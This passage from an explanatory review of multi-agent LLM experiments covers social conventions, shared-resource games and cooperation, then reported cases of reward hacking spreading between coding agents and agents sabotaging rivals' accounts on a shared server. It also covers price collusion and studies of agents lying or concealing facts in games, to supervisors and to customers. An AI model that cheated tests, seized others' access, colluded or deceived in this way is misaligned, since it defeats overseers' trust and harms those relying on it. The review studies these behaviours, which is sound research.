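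A version with only two names, Q and M, shows how this happens. Suppose two agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, Ada and Ben, start with empty memories. Each picks M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. If Ada picks Q and Ben picks M, both lose 50 points, and the program records the round in each agent's memory before pairing them with new partners. Ada then picks M 95.1% of the time and Ben picks Q 99.5% of the time, because the model nearly always switches after a failure. If they had matched, each would have repeated the successful name at least 99% of the time.

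A failed pair therefore mostly swaps names, which leaves the totals about the same. Agents start to favour M when they have two rounds to look back on. After failing in both rounds, an agent that played M and then Q returns to M 84.8% of the time, while one that played Q and then M returns to Q only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the share choosing M rises to 56.3%. Agents then encounter M more often, succeed with it more often and keep using it. M became the shared name in all 40 runs.

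Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because no agent showed a preference while its memory was empty, so testing a single agent in that state would have missed it. They also tested how many committed agents, which always use the rival name, are needed to overturn an established one.

| Model | Runs won by M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
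|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The zero means that a Llama 3.1 population drifted to M without any pressure after agreeing on Q. Claude's result is close to the threshold of about 25% found in similar experiments with people. Claude's bias towards M is doubtful, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

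Short memories make these reversals possible. With five committed agents among 24, an ordinary agent meets one in 5 of every 23 pairings, so on average about one of its five remembered rounds is a failure against the rival name. The long period of agreement before that has already dropped out of the prompt. (The Llama 3 agents remembered only three rounds, so that row isn't strictly comparable with the others.)

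The agents seem to settle on a shared name reliably. They still did so when the researchers changed the prompt's wording, the number of names and the size of the population, up to 200 agents. Which name wins depends much more on the details. With Llama 3, the favoured letter won every run when the names were Q and M, but only 24 of 40 runs when they were F and J.

### A lake that five agents share

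*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of shared resources. Unlike players of the naming game, each agent in GovSim can gain in the short run by taking more than its share. Five agents running on the same model fish one lake, graze one pasture or pollute one river, and the arithmetic is the same in all three scenarios. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent chooses its catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses.

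The agents can each take 10 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tons grow back only to 50, and the same catch the next month would empty the lake.

Piatti and colleagues found that all but the most powerful models of the time failed to sustain the resource, and that even the best had a survival rate below 54%. They also found that conversation between the agents was key to sustaining it.

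The prompt can include a hint, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. Agents that read it no longer have to work out the 10-ton limit themselves. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the hint and the conversation, so agents see only the current stock and everyone's past harvests. Survival rates from these versions therefore measure different abilities.

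Newer models have not always done better. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a shared-resource game in which one agent is a king and the others are peasants. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the only model to survive all 12 rounds. The later reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 averaged 7.2 and 3.8 rounds. In one GPT-4o run, the king took nothing in the first round to show restraint, and the peasants responded with moderate demands. o3 and GPT-5 usually failed by thinking only about the current round and assuming the worst of the king. That could be a sensible response to a powerful stranger, so these results don't show how either model would do among equals.

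### Strategies handed to the next generation

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether cooperation can build up over generations. In its donor game, 12 agents start with 10 units each. The program pairs them up in every round. One agent in each pair gives away as much as it likes, and the other receives double that amount. After 12 rounds, the average is 30,720 units if everyone always gives everything, compared with 10 if nobody gives anything.

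The same two agents never meet twice, so a recipient cannot give anything back to its donor. Generosity benefits a donor only if other agents know about it and reward it. Each donor's prompt therefore includes what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that round's recipient had given in the round before, and so on, for at most three steps. It also includes a one-sentence strategy that the donor wrote at the start. After each game, the six richest agents survive, and six new ones write strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores.

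Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations five times for each model. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. The evolved strategies diverged in the same way. One first-generation Claude strategy opened with a gift of 40%, and one from the tenth generation opened with 62%. The corresponding GPT-4o strategies opened with 20% and 6%. The tenth-generation Claude strategy also included detailed rules for punishing stinginess, and a rule for the last 14% of rounds that could never take effect because agents aren't told when the game will end.

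Only three of the five Claude runs became cooperative. First-generation agents in those three gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average, against 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society may need to start above some threshold to become cooperative. This is plausible, but if the starting level made no difference, the three cooperative runs would have had the three highest starts by chance one time in ten.

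In another version, donors could pay to destroy some of a recipient's wealth. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents did it in 0.06% of encounters and became richer on average than in the original game. Punishments this rare are unlikely to have changed behaviour directly, but the threat of punishment in the prompt may have encouraged generosity. The increase may also be due to chance variation across the five runs.

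The transfer of strategies also allows two explanations. Generous agents may have prospered and passed on their methods, or Claude may tend to write a more generous strategy whenever it revises an old one. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out the second. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different game by adding a condition without selection. If behaviour still changes in the same direction without selection, the rewriting must be responsible.

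### One sentence about the group

Hansen and colleagues changed the goal in the prompt in the Energy Society, the simulation in which agents answer exam questions to earn energy. One version told agents to maximise their own energy, and the other told them to maximise the total energy of all five. The agents ran on small models from the Gemma, Nemotron and Qwen families. Both versions used the same models, rules and ten-round memory, so any consistent difference between them should come from the goal.

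Agents told to look after themselves never donated energy in the five baseline runs. With a group goal instead, the agent running on Gemma used 29% of its actions to donate. Nearly all donations in the society went to the two agents with the largest models, which kept running out of energy because the rules deducted more energy per token from larger models. Without this extra deduction, no agent ran out and the group goal produced no donations, so the prompt led to donations only when other agents needed energy.

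These rescues may not have helped the group. The two largest agents earned back less than half of the energy they spent. Gemma never ran out of energy under the selfish goal but did in two of the five group runs.

Each round began with a discussion in which agents recommended actions to one another. When Hansen and colleagues removed this discussion, the number of times several agents chose the same question rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run under the selfish goal, and from 8.6 to 21.4 under the group goal. Removing memory had little effect on these clashes. Agents apparently used the discussion to divide up the work and their memory to judge which questions were worth attempting. The researchers also let agents sabotage a question, at little loss to themselves, so that it gave no reward. Only one agent did so, four times, all under the selfish goal.

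### When remembering more helps

Several recent experiments vary memory length. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play one another for up to 500 rounds while seeing between 0 and 80 past rounds. They tested seven open-weight models on four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the public goods game, players contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. The researchers instructed agents to maximise their long-term total and to reason before deciding, and told them that another round was very likely. The table gives the share of cooperative moves in three of the 28 combinations of model and game.

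| Past rounds visible | GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | Llama 3.3 70B, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 47.4% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 75.4% | 92.1% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 50.4% | 36.2% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 23.1% | 23.4% | 100.0% |
| 80 | 4.0% | 20.6% | 100.0% |

A little memory greatly increased cooperation in these three cases, because an agent with no record of past rounds can't reward it. Longer memory then sharply reduced cooperation in two of them and made no difference in the third. Liu and colleagues report a decline in 18 of the 28 combinations, while cooperation stayed at or above 95% in the other ten. Some of the declines were small, such as Mistral 7B's in the trust game, from 37.8% with two visible rounds to 34.8% with 80.

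Long prompts can make models less accurate, so the researchers tested whether length alone explained the drop in cooperation. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. The content of the records therefore mattered more than their number, as in the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues found in agents performing tasks. With an 80-round history, a betrayal and any retaliation each stay in the prompt for 80 rounds, giving the model a growing record of uncooperative behaviour to continue.

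Reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B with 80 visible rounds cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision and 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues observe that the written reasoning often lists past betrayals, which can make another betrayal easier to justify.

The character prompt can change how much harm memory does. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on a two-dimensional plane, where they could move and play the prisoner's dilemma with nearby agents. Each agent saw up to three past meetings with each neighbour. In one condition, the prompt also gave each agent scores for five personality traits.

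| Past meetings visible per neighbour | Cooperation with personality scores | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

Even the agents without a history cooperated in Hishiki and colleagues' study. They could always see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, so this "no memory" condition resembles one visible round in Liu and colleagues' study, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The personality scores explain much of the collapse, because less agreeable agents cooperated less and their betrayals then entered their neighbours' histories. The starting moves were also random, so half were betrayals, and any agent with a memory began by reading about them.

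Agents can also use memory to track reputation, but the evidence on its effects is mixed. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the donor's information from three steps to one, Claude's improvement over the generations shrank and Gemini's disappeared. By contrast, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues found in *CoopEval* (2026) that reputation worked better with shorter histories. Their models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), where agents pass on gossip about one another, a memory for reflections helped some weaker models but was not the main cause of cooperation.

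More memory therefore tends to help when it contains information the agent needs for its next decision, and to hurt when it mostly records past wrongs. A town designer who wanted Oskar to forgive Ruth might do better by limiting how many past quarrels his prompt includes than by writing "forgiving" in his description, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly. Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and some of the stronger ones in Liu and colleagues' study kept cooperating even when their reasoning mentioned past betrayals.

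### A teammate who got away with it

Kade's thefts in the mixed town could have come from the neighbours' bad example or from a private quarrel. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the influence of example directly by controlling which agents saw another agent cheat. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments and recorded the design, sample size and main measure before each. The experiments involved 20,111 agents in total, counting an agent again for every round it played.

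Each agent gets a programming problem with a faulty test that expects a wrong answer, so correct code fails. The prompt forbids special treatment of the test and tells the agent to stop and explain if it can't complete the task. An agent cheats by writing code that returns the wrong answer the test expects. Agents in teams can also open a file of their teammates' earlier code, usually labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which produced these results:

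| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, but no teammates' work | 44% |
| One teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the main effect is very large. The effect doesn't depend entirely on other agents. In the second row, one sentence about how acceptance worked was enough to start the cheating, even though the prompt still forbade it.

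Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label acts as permission. The audit result supports this, because only the code's status had changed. But a teammate's cheat also shows agents a working way to pass an otherwise impossible test, and agents often copied cheats marked as rejected. Both explanations are probably right. The wording of the cheat mattered too, since agents copied other agents' code in 48 of 84 cases but the experimenters' code in only 11 of 84.

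Whether the cheating continued depended largely on memory. Vaid gave agents a second problem without showing them any teammates' work. If the first problem was still in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect evidently came from parts of the conversation that the notes left out.

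Vaid tested how far cheating would spread by placing agents in networks of 256, where each saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The spread depended heavily on the task, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another problem.

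Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke early. In teams where the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

The choice of model made the largest difference. When agents could see one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated (up from 9%), as did 58% of gpt-5.6-terra agents (up from 17%), but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may not resist bad examples as well. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

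### Conflicting orders, private facts and matching prices

Unlike the agents in Vaid's teams, who all had the same task, the three agents in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) had incompatible ones. Each had instructions to translate the same program into a different language on a shared server, and none knew at first that the others existed. All three ran on the same Claude model and kept working for four hours, so each could respond to what the others had done. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

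The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their programs as someone else's. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the others or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had seized control and then given it back. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a speed contest to decide which language to keep, and the losers abandoned their instructions.

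The large difference between models suggests that the conflict wasn't inevitable, but the set-up encouraged it by giving the agents powerful access to the server and assigning each a goal it could reach only if the others failed. Researchers could measure how much of the fighting came from surprise by telling the agents at the start that their colleagues might have different orders.

In another experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The shared facts favoured the worse option, and facts known only to individual members favoured the better one. For example, four residents choosing between two bakeries to buy might all know that the first is cheap and busy, while only one knows that its oven is about to fail. The group will choose well only if that resident mentions the oven and the others give it enough weight.

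Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on other Claude models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could judge the evidence but failed to combine it. Trusting a lone agent more would help here, but it can do harm when that agent is lying. Anthropic also tested agents that relied on four scouts for information, one of them programmed to lie. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

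Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale cost and told each to maximise its own profit. In the Bertrand model, the standard economic model of this market, sellers undercut one another until the price falls close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without it, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings, which Anthropic also describes as collusion.

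The agreements in the private channel are clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because copies of one model with the same costs and instructions may reach the same price independently. In a separate Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their branch of a shared project the same name. Sellers running on different companies' models would be less likely to match by accident, so high matching prices among them would be better evidence that the agents were responding to one another.

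## Experiments on deception

Anthropic programmed one of its four scouts to lie to test the agent that relied on them. Other researchers study whether agents lie without being programmed to, and how well they do it. Their results range from no lies to deception in every run, and the same model can produce results near both extremes. Much of this variation comes from what researchers prompt the agents to do and what they count as deception.

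### Three conditions

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AI-LieDar*, adopt a common definition of deception by language models: the systematic production of false beliefs in order to accomplish some task. To apply this to a single agent, a researcher has to establish three things:

1. The agent said, hid or did something likely to give another agent a false belief.
2. The model had the truth available at the time, usually because it was in the prompt.
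3. The false belief would help the agent towards a goal.

Oskar's claim that his till was empty meets all three conditions if his prompt listed the 12 coins, since the lie puts off a creditor. The claim fails the second condition if the prompt gave an out-of-date balance or the model invented a balance (an error known as hallucination).

None of the conditions requires the model itself to want anything, so they are also consistent with the role-play account. On that account, a lie may reveal more about the story than about the model.

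Researchers disagree most about which behaviours count as deception. Su and colleagues distinguish falsification (asserting something false), concealment (leaving out something important) and equivocation (being vague or changing the subject). A study that counts all three will report far more deception than one that counts only false statements.

Studies also differ in what the prompt asks for, which limits what a lie can tell the researcher.

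| The prompt | What lies can reveal |
|---|---|
| Gives the character a role that requires lying | How well the model lies |
| Gives the character a goal that a lie would help | How readily the model lies |
| Forbids lying | Whether the goal can outweigh the ban |

### A liar who forgets the story

Lying gets harder over time because an agent's prompt may not include what the agent said earlier. Suppose the mill pays Oskar on Thursday, but on Friday he tells Ruth that he can't repay her because the mill still owes him money. On Saturday a customer called Nils asks Oskar how business is. Oskar's prompt contains the mill's payment but not his excuse, so he says that the mill has just settled its bill. On Monday Ruth tells Nils that she is waiting for the mill to pay Oskar, and Nils tells her that Oskar said it already had.

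If Oskar were honest, his program would need to retrieve only the record of the payment. To maintain the lie, it must also retrieve the record of his excuse whenever the mill comes up with anyone who might talk to Ruth. A search for records relevant to "how is business?" could easily miss the excuse. In an eight-player game, the other seven players form 21 pairs that could compare what a liar told them.

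Ruth needs a good memory too. If her program shortened Friday's conversation to "Oskar can't pay yet", she has nothing to compare with Nils's news. *Beyond Survival* (2025) describes a similar lapse in the party game Werewolf. The Witch, who can save the victim of a night attack, had saved a villager, but then believed a werewolf who claimed to have been the victim.

### Games that require lying

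In a hidden-role game, some players must conceal which side they are on. An early example for language models was *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), in which players search a house for the key to escape while one of them secretly kills the others. After each murder, the survivors talk and vote on whom to banish. The killers often lied and blamed other players, which measurably affected the votes. Researchers have also used Avalon, in which hidden traitors try to sabotage the loyal players' missions.

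Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, ran 31,472 games of Werewolf among eight models available in early 2026. Each game has two werewolves, who know each other, and six players on the village side. Each night the werewolves choose someone to kill, the Doctor protects one player, and the Seer learns one player's role. Each day the survivors debate and vote on whom to exile. The village wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win when there are as many of them as remaining villagers. The prompt tells every player to put the team's victory ahead of personal survival, so a werewolf who confessed would be disobeying the prompt.

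The researchers estimated how much each model contributed to its side's chances of winning in each role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did well both as werewolves and as villagers, while GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were weak as the Seer, who has to share true information without attracting suspicion.

A win rate depends on the rules as well as on the players' skill at lying. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats in 500 games of Werewolf under each of several sets of rules. Under the standard rules, the werewolves won 26.6% of games. The model was no better at lying under a second set of rules, but the werewolves won 43.3% of games after the researchers restricted whom the Doctor could protect, stopped exiling a random player after a tied vote, and rotated the order of speaking and voting.

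*WOLF* (2025) measures lying and detection separately. Over 100 games of Werewolf, the werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. When other players flagged a statement as deceptive, they were right 71–73% of the time, but their overall accuracy, which also reflects the lies they missed, was only 52%.

Among Us adds physical action. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a Minecraft version with two impostors and six crewmates. The crewmates complete small tasks around the map, and the impostors try to kill them without witnesses. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency, everyone meets to talk and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing the tasks or ejecting both impostors, and the impostors win if time runs out or the surviving crewmates no longer outnumber them.

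Twelve models played 1,152 games. Their win rates as impostors ranged from 36.5% for two small open models to 70.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The three best impostors pretended to do crewmates' tasks 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 for the three worst. Six models are too few to prove that this pretence won games, but the difference suggests that much of the deception would not appear in a transcript of the meetings.

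*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 text-only games of Among Us and found that agents deceived mostly by equivocating. Deception increased under social pressure but rarely improved win rates, so talk may matter less than results from other games suggest.

Ahn and colleagues also varied parts of the agents' programs in 192 matches with two models. Some impostors had a simple log of recent events, and others had a second model that tracked what each player seemed to believe. The difference in win rates was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between a prompt that described deceptive tactics and one that gave only the rules and the role. The crewmates' programs may have mattered more. When GPT-4.1 mini played all the characters, changing the crewmates' memory and planning together cut the impostors' win rate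 from 60% to 25%. With Qwen3.6-27B, the same change raised it from 44% to 52%.

### Do good liars catch other liars?

Across the twelve models, win rates as impostor and as crewmate had a correlation of 0.71. In the 192 matches with varied programs, crewmates won 105 times, 98 by finishing the tasks and only seven by voting out the impostors. If the larger tournament was similar, the correlation mostly reflects how well a model finds its way around the map and gets things done, rather than a link between skill at lying and skill at detecting lies.

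Werewolf is a better test because the village can win only by voting. The two Gemini models played both sides well, and GPT-5 mini played both badly, so general ability probably helps with both lying and catching lies. But a model that spots the werewolf will still lose if it can't persuade any other villagers. A direct test would score each model on the lies it gets others to believe and on the lies it catches, then compare the two scores across many models.

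### Cicero's promises

Cicero, which Meta published in 2022, combined a language model with a strategic planner to play the board game Diplomacy. Players lead rival European powers and negotiate in private, but no rule makes them keep their promises. They write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. Cicero played at the level of strong humans, and its creators emphasised their efforts to make it honest.

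*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) disputes Meta's description of Cicero, its Diplomacy-playing agent, as largely honest. In one game Cicero, playing France, conspired with Germany to trick England. Once England believed that Cicero was protecting the North Sea, Cicero told Germany that the two countries were ready to attack. In another game, it broke an agreement with Russia by attacking.

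Cicero's promise to England is much stronger evidence of deception than the attack on Russia, because Cicero made the promise as part of an existing plot, whereas a change of plan could explain the attack. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) points out that a broken commitment is not always a lie, since a player might promise peace sincerely and attack later because the position has changed. The analysis therefore compares a power's initial intentions, its messages and its final orders.

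Cicero is now mainly of historical interest because its design differs from that of a general chatbot playing a character. But the same problem arises whenever researchers compare promises with later actions.

### When a lie would help

Su and colleagues moved from games to everyday conflicts between honesty and a goal. In one scenario, an agent represents a health department that wants public support for a flu vaccine. In the prompt, the department knows that the vaccine doesn't work and causes heart problems in 5% of cases, but the other person doesn't. The prompt also includes one reason to lie and one reason not to. GPT-4o, playing a member of the public, then asks for a clear answer.

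Six models, all from 2024 or earlier, took part in 2,160 such conversations, and none was truthful more than half the time. GPT-4o was truthful 41% of the time and Llama 3 70B 7%. Most of GPT-4o's failures were concealment or equivocation, and it made outright false statements in 6% of conversations.

The researchers then removed parts of the prompt in scenarios where the agent stood to gain something concrete, such as a sale.

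| Prompt | GPT-4o truthful | Llama 3 70B truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 37.5% | 6.7% |
| Without the reason to lie | 70.0% | 51.7% |
| Without the reason not to lie | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Without the note that the other person doesn't know | 48.3% | 8.3% |

One sentence about the benefits of lying therefore accounts for much of the dishonesty. Without that sentence, the agents still had a goal that honesty could harm, and GPT-4o was not truthful in 30% of conversations. Adding an instruction that "honesty is the top priority" made all the models more truthful, but some lies remained.

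### Reporting to a supervisor

A single conversation leaves little time for deception to develop. In *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a worker agent completed 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up company. A supervisor agent judged each attempt, could ask for up to two more, and kept a running score of its trust in the worker from −1 to 1. The supervisor could see its latest seven exchanges with the worker in full and a summary of the earlier ones. During about half of the tasks, an event added pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw unless a report arrived within two weeks. Afterwards, GPT-5 acted as an auditor, reading the entire history and marking each deceptive exchange.

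Eleven models played the worker, with 20 runs each. The auditor marked 21% of exchanges as deceptive for Claude Sonnet 4, 64% for GPT-4o and 79% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Deception generally increased with pressure. DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose from 21% at the lowest pressure level to 48% at the highest. GPT-4o's rate rose and then fell at the highest level. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to more explicit caution about risks, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

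Workers with higher deception rates generally ended up with less trust. Part of this relationship was built in, because the supervisor's and auditor's prompts both count it as deception when a worker presents outside information as internal data. In one exception, the auditor marked o3 as deceptive almost twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4 (41% against 21%), yet the supervisor trusted o3 more (0.30 against 0.09).

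Xu and colleagues describe chains of deception, in which small lapses lead to larger ones. For example, Qwen3 cited files from earlier tasks without identifying them as such, and the supervisor praised the work. In the next task, Qwen3 attributed a figure of 33% to a file that didn't contain it. Despite repeated requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not identify which round its sources came from, though it wrote that it had "internalized the requirements" for citing them.

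The Gemini case is more convincing because the model had the supervisor's complaint and then claimed to have dealt with it. Qwen3's invented figure looks just like an ordinary hallucination. The auditor was supposed to mark deception only when the worker plausibly intended to mislead for advantage, but a worker who has to please a supervisor can gain from almost any convenient mistake. Models that needed more attempts had higher deception rates (correlation 0.72). Xu and colleagues suggest that weaker workers resort to deception, but weaker workers also make more mistakes, some of which the auditor may have counted as lies.

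For four models, the researchers compared their usual audit of the whole history with an audit of only the step after each event. The full audit gave deception rates 7.1 percentage points higher on average. GPT-4o's rate rose from 51% to 64%.

### Is the agent only obeying?

An agent playing a werewolf in the game Werewolf has to lie to follow its prompt, so its lies are poor evidence that the model would lie elsewhere. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) extends this objection to an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4, playing an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its boss. The experimenters did not tell GPT-4 to lie, but they supplied the role, the goal and the temptation, so it may simply have continued a story about a crooked trader.

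One way to test the objection is to compare agents that are tempted to lie with agents that are ordered to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces KnownLieBench, in which agents handle customer-service cases such as refunds and insurance claims. Each model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. If it answers correctly, it talks to the customer under one of several prompts. One prompt gives the model a private business reason to deny the claim but doesn't mention lying, and another orders it to deny the claim and give a false explanation.

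Across 18 models, agents lied in about 24–25% of cases with the business reason and about 69% with the order. The averages hide large differences, as these results with initially distrustful customers show:

| Model | Business reason only | Ordered to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |
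| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 98% |

Obedience explains most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's lies but much less of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. It can't explain the differences between models in the middle column, because they all had the same incentive and none was ordered to lie. The gap between the two columns overstates the effect of the order itself, because the prompt with the order also included a deceptive role and worked examples.

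The customer kept a memory and a level of trust from one case to the next. The customer's initial trust barely changed how often agents lied. But among the 11 models that lied most readily, the share of lies that succeeded under the business reason rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones.

Explicitly permitting agents to lie has a smaller effect than ordering them to. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a survival game announced what they would do next. Their announcements were false 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% with it. Giving them a memory of their neighbours changed these rates little. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents bidding for work deceived in more than 84% of single-turn bids when the prompt didn't mention deception. Permission increased the density of deception in GPT-5's bids but didn't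 help it win.

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, gave agents a secret but no instruction about lying. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and an agent alone in one of them gets 2 points, while two agents who share one get 1 point each. The fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. One agent knows which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone does. The agents talk for 35 seconds and then have another 35 seconds to talk and vote for a room.

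The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 runs. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 59% for Claude Sonnet 5, 78% for GLM-5.2, and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Yet Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 had almost never lied for a business reason in KnownLieBench.

The difference comes partly from the definition of deception. Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others. The two larger Claude models usually proposed the death room to somebody else, and Grok usually stayed silent or went along with a plan that put somebody there. Only one run in 392 fell into the category for false statements about the rooms or the agent's own knowledge. KnownLieBench's main measure counts only false claims, so it would have missed most of this behaviour.

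The prompt may also have encouraged secrecy. It instructed every agent to maximise its score and described the informed agent's knowledge as secret, so a model could reasonably have treated silence as part of the game. But honest agents got a food room to themselves about as often as deceptive ones, so a high score didn't require deception.

When Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, even though the scoring was the same. This is the clearest evidence against simple obedience. Deception fell from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, but stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The researchers suspect that the other agents' questions forced the informed agent to choose between confessing and denying. In line with this, runs with false statements rose from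 one to 42, and in 39 of the 42 the informed agent denied having the information. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal had much less effect. Only Claude Opus 5 changed substantially, with deception falling from 100% to 76%.

Telling everyone that an informed player existed also made honest warnings more useful. In the original game, agents that voiced doubts about an honest warning entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for agents that didn't. At least one uninformed agent entered in 88% of the honest runs. After the change, this happened in one of 229 honest runs. An agent that distrusts everybody would do badly in this game, although it would catch many liars in Werewolf.

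Changing the model while keeping the prompt gives further evidence that the prompt isn't the only cause of deception. With Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent, deception occurred in 86% of runs. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activations in a direction associated with honesty, deception disappeared at the strongest setting. Extra honesty training reduced it to 6%. The prompt created an opportunity to deceive in all these runs, but whether the agent did so depended largely on the model.

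### How researchers establish that an agent lied

The strongest evidence of deception is a log that contradicts what an agent said, such as the credit ledger in Emergence World, although the agent may not have known that its statement was false. Logs are even weaker evidence that a promise was deceptive, because an agent may change its mind after getting new information. The survival game counts any announced plan that an agent doesn't carry out as deception, so it doesn't distinguish these agents from ones that lied.

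Message delivery can also affect how a run is classified. In Casey and colleagues' game, messages could arrive late or with their endings missing, so a warning that an agent wrote might never have reached the others. The researchers classified each run twice, once from what the informed agent wrote and once from what the others received, and the two classifications differed in 13 of 392 runs.

A player's secret role is also an unreliable label for lies, because an impostor can say many true things in a meeting. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests lie detectors on statements from Among Us, therefore used a judging model to compare each statement with what the player knew, and kept only the statements on which two passes agreed. Crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers had to create examples by replaying scenes with an instruction to assert a particular falsehood.

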